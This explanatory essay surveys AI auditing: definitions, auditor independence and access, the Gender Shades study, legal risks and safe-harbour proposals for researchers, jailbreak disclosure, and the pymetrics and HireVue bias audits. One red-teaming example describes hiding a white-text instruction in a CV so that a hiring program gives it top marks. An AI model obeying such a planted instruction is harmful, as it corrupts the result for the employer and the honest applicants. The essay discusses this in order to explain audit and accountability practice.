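# What AI auditors disagree about: methods, scope and independence

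## What an AI audit is and where auditors disagree

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a claim, standard or question, with a reported conclusion. The claim can be narrow, such as "this program treats men and women alike", or broad, such as "this company keeps its most capable models secure".

Suppose a software firm sells employers a program for scoring job applications and advertises that it does not disadvantage women. An auditor counts how many men and women the program passes in a few thousand past applications. If it passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75, below the 80 per cent mark that US employment tests commonly use as a first sign of unequal treatment. The count becomes an audit when someone compares it with the firm's claim and reports the result.

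Published definitions of an AI audit share a rough core but differ in what else they require. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a new MIT Press book that defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a "qualified party" do the examining, and that it examine an organisation's records and activities as well as its technology. These differences reflect two of the disagreements discussed later, over who is qualified to audit and whether to audit the system or the company.

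AI auditors have little in common. Academics, journalists and campaign groups test systems that they suspect of doing harm, often without asking permission. According to the survey of audit types in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the "big four" accounting firms and specialist audit companies sell checks as a service. Cybersecurity assessors have moved into the same market. Non-profit organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test the most capable models, and so do state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance goods and services in the UK, about 80 of them specialists.

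Their readers vary as much. A company may want to find faults before a launch, a hospital may be deciding whether to buy a system, an insurer may need to set a premium, and a regulator may be building a case. As Diakopoulos stresses, an audit only produces information, and somebody else has to act on it.

The company under review is the *auditee*. People who test the most capable models are usually called *evaluators*, and LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) uses that word for those who would carry out the mandatory audits that California and dozens of countries want. The companies that build such models are *frontier AI developers*. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best.

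### First, second and third parties

In a *first-party audit*, the firm that makes the hiring tool has its own staff test it. They can read the code, look at the applications the tool learned from, and talk to the engineer who built it. In a *second-party audit*, a contractor or business partner tests the tool. For example, the firm might pay a consultant, who receives some of that material under contract and reports back to the firm. A *third-party audit* is done by an outsider with no stake in the result. For example, a university team with no contract or money from the firm can send in invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores.

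Researchers disagree about what to call a paid consultant. Groves and colleagues call the consultant a second party because of the contract. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) record a convention under which a third party is an "ostensibly independent" body engaged specifically to do the audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Under that convention, the consultant is a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits whom the auditee did not hire. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), even a different team inside the same company counts as a second party.

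An "independent third-party audit" in a press release may be a report that the company paid for or an investigation that it never wanted. The term tells a reader more when it is used strictly, for auditors with no stake in the result. Raji and colleagues note that people conventionally do not count the work of journalists, academics and non-profits as audits, although these outsiders uncovered some of the most striking cases of algorithmic bias.

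Consent is separate from payment. In an *adversarial audit*, the auditor chooses the questions and proceeds without the auditee's consent or help. In a *cooperative audit*, the two sides agree to the audit, and the auditee provides access and helps set the terms. A university team can do either. Cooperation brings a risk of *capture*, in which the auditor comes to share the auditee's interests or outlook.

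What an auditor can see also varies, and three terms describe it:

- *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. The university team with its invented applications has this. According to Brundage and colleagues, so do most outside evaluators of AI models today.
- *White-box access* is the ability to inspect a model's internals and to modify them. The internals include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input).
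- *Outside-the-box access* is access to information around the model, such as training data, documents, internal test results and staff. The consultant might get this without ever touching the model itself.

The last kind can involve much of a company's internal activity. Brundage and colleagues' list of things an auditor might ask for includes board minutes, computing records, escalation emails, attendance at meetings and casual conversations with employees.

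### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance

An *evaluation* measures or analyses what a system or organisation is like. The ratio of 0.75 came from an evaluation. An auditor then asks whether the sample was fair, whether the firm sells the same version that it tested, and whether the ratio supports the advertisement. Brundage and colleagues use *verification* to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and *assessment* to cover both evaluation and verification.

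*Red-teaming* is adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system fail. A red-teamer might use white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the hiring program to give it top marks. *Assurance* is an auditor's stated degree of confidence, after defined checks, that a claim is true. Financial auditors use this sense when they distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. The British government uses the word more broadly, for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust, so an audit is one kind of assurance among several.

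People rarely keep to these distinctions. *Pragmatic auditing* explains that under ISO standards one audits a process and evaluates a product, so our count of job applications could not be an audit. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) found people using "algorithm audit" both for this kind of targeted bias test and for a broad inspection by a regulator. When Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts in the field, several with a background in areas like financial services objected to any informal use of "audit", because the word carries regulatory weight there. Others found it a handy shorthand for clients. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common either view is, but they show that practitioners disagree.

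*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on system integration audits in AI, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and looked more like evaluations. Over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals.

In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck separates generating facts from analysing evidence, a distinction that applies across all the labels. When METR or UK AISI tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, it generates a fact. When METR reviews a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it analyses evidence that someone else assembled. Buck suspects that the two jobs need different skills, and finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate them. This seems right at least as a warning, since being excellent at breaking into a computer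 system doesn't show that a team can weigh a company's whole case for safety.

Some of the disagreements in this field are therefore about words. Miranda Bogen, who started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, described this pattern in a 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*. People all agree that auditing is important, then find that one of them meant frontier models and another meant classifiers, the simpler programs that sort things into categories. Vague terms also weaken laws. For example, "red-teaming" may mean letting a varied group of people search freely for unforeseen harms, or having specialists attack one particular safeguard, and a company can satisfy a loosely written requirement with whichever is easier.

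The same looseness allows *audit-washing*, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to suggest that its system has been properly checked. Raji and colleagues point to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups using a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The main complaint against Clearview was about how it had obtained its pictures of faces, which an accuracy test can't assess and which led to legal action in several jurisdictions.

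Better definitions would not end every dispute, though. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observed that an independent evaluation presented as an audit needs criteria for both the audit and the auditor. But Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that independent evaluations can check what companies claim, but that the science is too young for them to certify that a system is safe.

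### Breadth and independence

In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) sets aside the confusing labels and asks how broad an assessment's question is and how independent the assessor is. Bogen divides breadth into four steps, which the right-hand column applies to the hiring tool.

| Breadth | What the assessor does | With the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a fixed list | Talks to rejected applicants and recruiters to learn what goes wrong |
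| Structured | Works through a defined set of harms | Takes sex, race, disability and privacy in turn |
| Focused | Investigates one harm, ideally by several methods | Studies disabled applicants through scores, interviews and employers' habits |
| Specific | Tests against one metric, benchmark or rule | Computes the ratio of women's to men's pass rates |

A specific test gives regulators a result they can compare across companies and act on. But it misses any harm that nobody thought to measure, and a company may tune its product to improve its score without fixing the underlying problem. Exploratory work can find unexpected problems, but critics can more easily dismiss it as unrigorous, and a company exploring its own product can avoid embarrassing topics.

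Independence ranges from low through moderate to high. For Bogen, it depends less on who employs the assessor than on who chooses the systems and questions, who decides what is published, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same client. On this view, an in-house audit team that is separate from the product's developers can have moderate independence, while an outside body can have little. Bogen discusses METR's early testing partnerships with AI companies under low independence, and notes that METR warned against treating them as meaningful oversight.

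The two dimensions can vary separately, but independence usually limits access. People close to a company can see a great deal, but outsiders have reason to doubt what they report. People with no ties to it can report freely but see little. In the hiring tool example, the university team's findings carry weight because the firm had no hand in them. But a program can pass every statistical test for bias while relying on stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal, and a team with black-box access may never find out. The team can also usually start only after the product is on sale, when applicants have already lost jobs, and it may not notice when the firm changes the program. The firm's own staff could have caught the fault before launch, but their managers could have shelved the finding. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal evaluations.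 Brundage and colleagues describe much the same problem in frontier AI. They say that company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors have credibility but lack access.

This trade-off between access and credibility usually holds, but there are exceptions. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discriminatory housing advertisements. As Bogen recounts it, the settlement required Meta to engage an outside reviewer, let the government object to Meta's candidate and ask the court to choose another, and listed the information Meta had to hand over. A reviewer in that position has both privileged access and a fair claim to independence. Where nobody can compel a company to give an auditor access, the company gives it as a favour, and the auditor has to worry about losing it.

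Bogen places real schemes on the two dimensions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit against a set bias metric, so it is highly specific and has medium to high independence. She considers it good for comparing companies but poor at spotting unfamiliar forms of discrimination. A developer's own open-ended red-teaming before a release addresses a broad question and has low independence.

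### The disputed questions

By late 2026 governments and companies were choosing between very different schemes for assessing AI. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists the main proposals. Some would create *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a state licenses or recognises to check AI developers against set requirements. Others would set up a single testing body, or have a government office approve systems before release. Others would place *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company for a period and can see some or most of what its staff see. Three US states have begun to build audits of frontier models into law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman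 sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Behind these choices lie six questions on which auditors disagree:

1. Should an auditor work with the company or against it?
2. Who should pay the auditor?
3. How much access to the model, the records and the staff does an audit need?
4. Should an audit cover one property of a system, the whole system or the whole company?
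5. How much of the result should the public see, and who may decide on *redaction*, the removal of information from a report before publication?
6. Who may call themselves an AI auditor?

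## 2014 to 2019: audits done without the company's consent

The method used in adversarial audits of software comes from tests of landlords and employers. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers send out testers or letters that differ in one respect, like the university team's invented job applications in the previous section. To test employers, they randomly choose which ones get a CV from "Emily" and which get an equally good one from "Lakisha". If the CVs from "Emily" get more replies, the name is the likely reason. Researchers don't ask the employers for permission, because an employer who knew about the test might behave differently.

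*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing internet platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, American Airlines' booking system. Travel agents used SABRE to book flights on many airlines, but it often listed an American flight first even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that modern platforms would disclose theirs unless forced, so they looked for ways to study a platform from outside.

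Sandvig and colleagues admitted that audit studies break ordinary research ethics, because the researchers deceive people, waste their time and hope to catch some of them doing wrong. They thought such studies acceptable only when the question matters a great deal. In 2001 a Columbia University business professor studying customer service sent restaurants made-up complaints of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

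Online audits also put individual companies under suspicion. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected organised corporate opposition, "particularly so from the guilty".

### Five ways to audit a platform

The most obvious method is a *code audit*, in which researchers read the program's code, but companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it could help spammers. Even an auditor who has the code may learn little, because it is unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and the harm may appear only when the program runs on particular data. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did.

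Researchers can instead ask users what the platform shows them, which Sandvig and colleagues call a *noninvasive user audit*. This method doesn't interfere with the platform and carries little legal risk. But people misremember, and they dislike discussing their health or income. Without random assignment, it is also hard to tell why one group got worse results than another.

In a *scraping audit*, a script sends the platform many requests and records what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. Scraping suits public information, but like the survey, it has trouble establishing causes, and it often breaks a site's terms of service.

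A *sock puppet audit* is the method most like the experiment with CVs. Researchers create fake users who differ in one attribute and compare how the platform treats them. They can give these users an HIV diagnosis or a low income, which makes sensitive subjects easier to study. But the fake accounts feed false data into the platform, and the company may call that harmful.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the *crowdsourced audit*, in which paid or volunteer users carry out the tests. They chose it largely because they thought a program posing as a person might break US anti-hacking law, while a person paid to follow a script probably would not. They called this distinction absurd.

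### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), probably the best-known adversarial audit of the decade, used a simpler design. It tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these programs through an *API*, a connection that lets a customer's software send in a picture and get back a label. The auditors used the services much as any software developer would.

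Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a balanced set of faces. In two existing test sets, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well while failing on darker faces. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for their high shares of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The lightest three types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women were the smallest of the four groups in the finished set, at 21.3 per cent, and lighter-skinned men were the largest, at 30.3 per cent.

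They ran the test in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each program labelled wrongly.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The last column shows how an average can hide a high error rate for one group. Microsoft's program was right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but it was wrong for 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. The overall error rate is the average of the four group rates, weighted by group size. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the faces, so they contributed 0.213 × 20.8, or about 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points. They therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of Microsoft's errors.

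Picture quality is an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistently good and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program still mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru note that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, and an auditor with black-box access can't inspect that data.

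### What the named companies did next

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the same programs to see whether publication had changed anything. They also described how the Gender Shades team had notified the companies. The procedure was modelled on computer security, where a researcher who finds a security flaw warns the vendor privately and publishes after a fixed period. The team sent all three companies the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017. *The New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named the companies.

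IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ 190. On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested all three again on the same faces, which nobody had shared with the companies. They also tested Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women, in per cent.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
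|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies' overall error rates fell too, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had not improved results for darker-skinned women by making their programs less accurate for other groups. IBM's program still performed poorly on darker-skinned women. Amazon's and Kairos's programs made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and their results were much like those of the named companies a year earlier.

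Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group to show that public naming caused the improvement, because nobody tested them in 2017. Their programs may have improved just as fast from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can draw no conclusion about the rate of improvement. The sample is also small, with only five companies, none of them chosen at random.

The companies provided better evidence that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains went to the group the audit had singled out, so the audit probably contributed. But the companies were privately warned, criticized in the press and named alongside competitors within a few weeks, and the study can't separate the effects. IBM, for example, may well have started work before any newspaper named it.

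A company could also lower its error rate on these portraits without making its product fairer, because the paper described the test set well enough for a company to rebuild it and tune its program to official portraits. Labelling sex is only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on another, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

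The repairs can also do harm. To diversify its training data, IBM collected photos of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. In June 2020, after large protests in the US over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product for a year. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years, but its influence on these decisions is impossible to separate from that of the protests. In a 2026 count, researchers examined how often companies respond to audits in general.

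### Wrong settings, old versions, broken terms

IBM ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only labels to which its program gave a confidence score above 99 per cent, while the auditors counted every label the program returned.

IBM's figure is of some use, because a careful customer might set such a threshold. But in Gender Shades, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold excludes many of the cases its program gets wrong. Microsoft and Face++ gave their customers no confidence scores. The auditors have the stronger argument, at least for customers who use a product with its default settings. Reporting results at several thresholds would have reduced the disagreement.

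Amazon objected in 2019 that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of its program. A company can make this complaint about almost any published audit, because it can update a product faster than researchers can publish. It is a good reason to date each result, as Raji and Buolamwini did, and to test again, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong for people who used the older version.

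Amazon also pointed out that labelling a face as male or female is different from identifying a suspect, the use that worried critics of its sales to police. This was a fair point about the audit's scope. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably has others, and the NIST results later that year made this more plausible for the industry as a whole.

Companies can also accuse auditors of breaking their rules. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Sandvig and colleagues had argued in 2014 that researchers should weigh a company's terms against the public benefit of a study, and sometimes disobey them. Otherwise a company could forbid investigation of its own wrongdoing by adding a sentence to its website.

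### Anti-hacking law and closed accounts

In 2014 auditors had reason to fear prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors could argue that a website's terms of service define what is authorised. One member of Sandvig's team received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must obey a site's terms, which made certain audits hard to publish. The team asked for a legal exception for audits in the public interest.

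Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

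These changes reduced the risk of prison, but companies could still sue. In *Radical Proposal* (2021), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researcher Deborah Raji complained that outside auditors had no legal protection and that some companies had gone to court to stop them gathering data. She wanted regulators to certify auditors and obtain data for them.

Generative AI made it easier for a company to stop an audit without a lawsuit. Anyone can run a web search without logging in, but testing a leading chatbot usually requires an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withholds most details to protect the researchers. In one case it describes, the artist Reid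 Southen, a co-author of the paper, showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, and he repeatedly lost access without explanation. Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Longpre and colleagues also collected impressions from people who test AI systems. Some chose milder subjects, such as text rather than disturbing images, to avoid trouble. Others shared findings only with close contacts. These impressions came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so they can't show how much research the companies deterred. Longpre and colleagues note that the sample excludes people who gave up before starting.

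### The safe harbour proposal

Their remedy was a *safe harbour*, a promise to protect researchers who follow agreed rules. In its legal part, a company promises not to sue, treats the testing as authorised under anti-hacking law and waives any terms that forbid it. In its technical part, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal and restores accounts it closed wrongly. Researchers in turn stay within the agreed scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

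Several companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered research on conventional security flaws, such as ones that let someone break into another person's account. The safe harbours did not clearly cover a researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, which left little protection for researchers whose findings embarrassed the company.

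One worry about a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, and that anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide within hours or days whether someone asking about explosives is an auditor. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, but concede that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

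In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI had already widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

Researchers asked for an exemption from the US ban on bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works so that they could study bias in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. At a workshop that month, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law needs to mention bias, discrimination and harmful outputs explicitly, because existing protections were written for software security. Geiger also asked for real examples of deterred research to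 show lawmakers.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues argued that companies can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation or granting blanket immunity. That month HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, released a standard promise for companies. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith AI researchers, exempts them from some of its terms and supports them if somebody else sues. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

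The ordinary terms remain restrictive. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited some form of "platform abuse". This category often included getting around a model's safeguards, which safety auditors often need to do.

### Where to report a flaw

Legal protection doesn't help much if nobody at the company reads the report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a proposal by 34 authors to adopt more of the practices used in computer security. A researcher would fill in a standard form naming the system, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For a harmful output, the form would also say how often it appears, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A coordination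 centre would then pass the report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. A trick that defeats one model often defeats others, so telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of part of this, released in July 2026. A person reporting a flaw enters as few as six pieces of information, and FLARE-AI prepares one report for many recipients. At its release, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

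Companies' own reporting channels vary widely, especially for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reviewed these channels in August in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google said such problems need long-term work across disciplines and directed users to the feedback buttons in its products. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from accepted applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

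Some secrecy is sensible, since a published jailbreak can help an attacker before the company fixes it. But Anthropic's agreement required its express consent to disclose even flaws it had already fixed, and that is much harder to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks had looser terms. Anyone could report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. The channel offered no payment and covered only Claude Fable 5.

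*Safe harbour* clauses have also spread to audits that companies invite. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes including one in the contract of an evaluator who works inside a company, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't lead the evaluator to narrow the tests or soften the conclusions. Such a clause doesn't protect auditors who work without the company's consent.

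## 2020 to 2021: audits by invitation, and the case for and against cooperation

While some researchers were fighting companies for the right to test their products, two sellers of hiring software paid outsiders to examine theirs. In 2020 pymetrics opened its source code to a team from Northeastern University, and HireVue hired a consultancy that read its documents and interviewed people with a stake in its product. Both companies got a favourable result and called the exercise an audit. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, later described the two audits as "very different" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

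### What the pymetrics auditors checked

pymetrics sells employers a way to screen applicants with twelve short games based on psychology experiments. First, some of the employer's best performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games. A program learns how their play differs from other people's, then scores applicants by how much they resemble the high performers. pymetrics promised that no client would receive a program that broke the four-fifths rule, the 80 per cent mark in the hiring example above.

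The contract, signed in March 2020, limited the audit to this promise. Within that limit, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, picked five questions, and they kept their tests secret from the company:

1. Does the code apply the rule correctly to the two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups that US regulators use?
2. Do the programs take sex or race as an input?
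3. Could a client get a biased program past the check by supplying false data?
4. Could a pymetrics employee release a biased program, by mistake or on purpose?
5. Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the check?

The team spent a day with pymetrics staff and received eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and seven came from finished client projects, but only one of the seven included its full data. pymetrics itself drew five of the seven at random. It had more than 600 active client projects that year, so the sample was small. After the analysis, the auditors watched an employee build and release a program, to check that the live process matched the files.

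pymetrics paid $104,465 for this. Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, the money went to the university in three instalments, and none of them depended on the result. Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, but worried that this would exploit graduate students and shut out future auditors who had no other income. pymetrics could read drafts 30 days before publication, start repairing any faults and have the repairs mentioned. It could remove trade secrets but could not otherwise edit the findings. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract and the budget, along with a signed promise not to work for pymetrics's competitors.

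On the first two questions, the auditors found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the programs did not use sex or race. For the third, they acted as a dishonest client, who might have one employee play the games 50 times and then invent performance records for 50 people. Every route through the code ended at the fairness check, and no biased program got past it, no matter how the team manipulated the data.

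On the fourth question, however, the auditors found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the check and uploading a program, and the live system did not repeat the check. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable. On the fifth question, they found that players from some groups left more games unfinished than players from other groups. pymetrics filled these gaps with the median player's result. The auditors tried other ways of filling them, and the program they tested still met the rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

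Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their audit excluded a lot. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule. They did not check whether the games predict how well anyone does a job, because they thought that was beyond their competence as computer scientists. This is a big gap, because choosing candidates by coin toss would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. They also left out custom programs, privacy, and pymetrics's yearly tests of programs already in use.

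The audit also excluded combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, because US regulators do not treat them as protected groups, and choosing a less accurate program to help one of them might invite a lawsuit. But the four-fifths rule can miss a large gap when auditors apply it to race and sex separately. Suppose a tool passes 46 per cent of white men, 54 per cent of white women, 54 per cent of Black men and 36 per cent of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Men then pass at a rate of 50 per cent and women at 45, a ratio of 0.9, and the rates for white and Black applicants are also 50 and 45. The tool meets the rule for both sex and race, although Black women pass only two-thirds as often as Black men. Gender Shades had found the highest error rates in a combined group of this kind. An auditor could at least have measured any such gap without telling pymetrics to choose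 a different program.

The auditors also assumed that pymetrics had given them honest material, and the live demonstration only partly tested this. Four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, are co-authors of the published paper, which is awkward for an arm's-length audit. According to the paper, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, though at the company's request they removed a section on how pymetrics trains its programs.

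### What HireVue's auditor examined

HireVue's software used recorded video interviews and games to score candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and willingness to learn. In the case the auditor examined, the highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, the lowest were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. HireVue had faced criticism since 2019, when AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil". The privacy group EPIC (2021) had also filed a complaint about the company with the US Federal Trade Commission.

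HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the work took place in April and May 2020 and covered one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA asked HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It then arranged their worries on a grid, discussed with HireVue which were most pressing, and reviewed the company's documents and plans for dealing with them.

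This method did find a problem. HireVue set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring such answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human review. This may not have helped the candidates, because an algorithm may score "I don't know" more harshly than a person would.

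The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA did not examine HireVue's code or training data. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affects people. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which repairs it had made.

### How HireVue described the result

HireVue (2021) announced the audit in January. It quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments" in a report on one type of assessment, so replacing "The" with "[HireVue]" made the conclusion sound much broader. HireVue also called the audited case "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

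In an article that Low (2021) reposted, Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, objected that the audit had not covered the products that had drawn the most criticism, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. Engler could not quote the passages that showed this, because HireVue let people download the report only after they promised not to share it.

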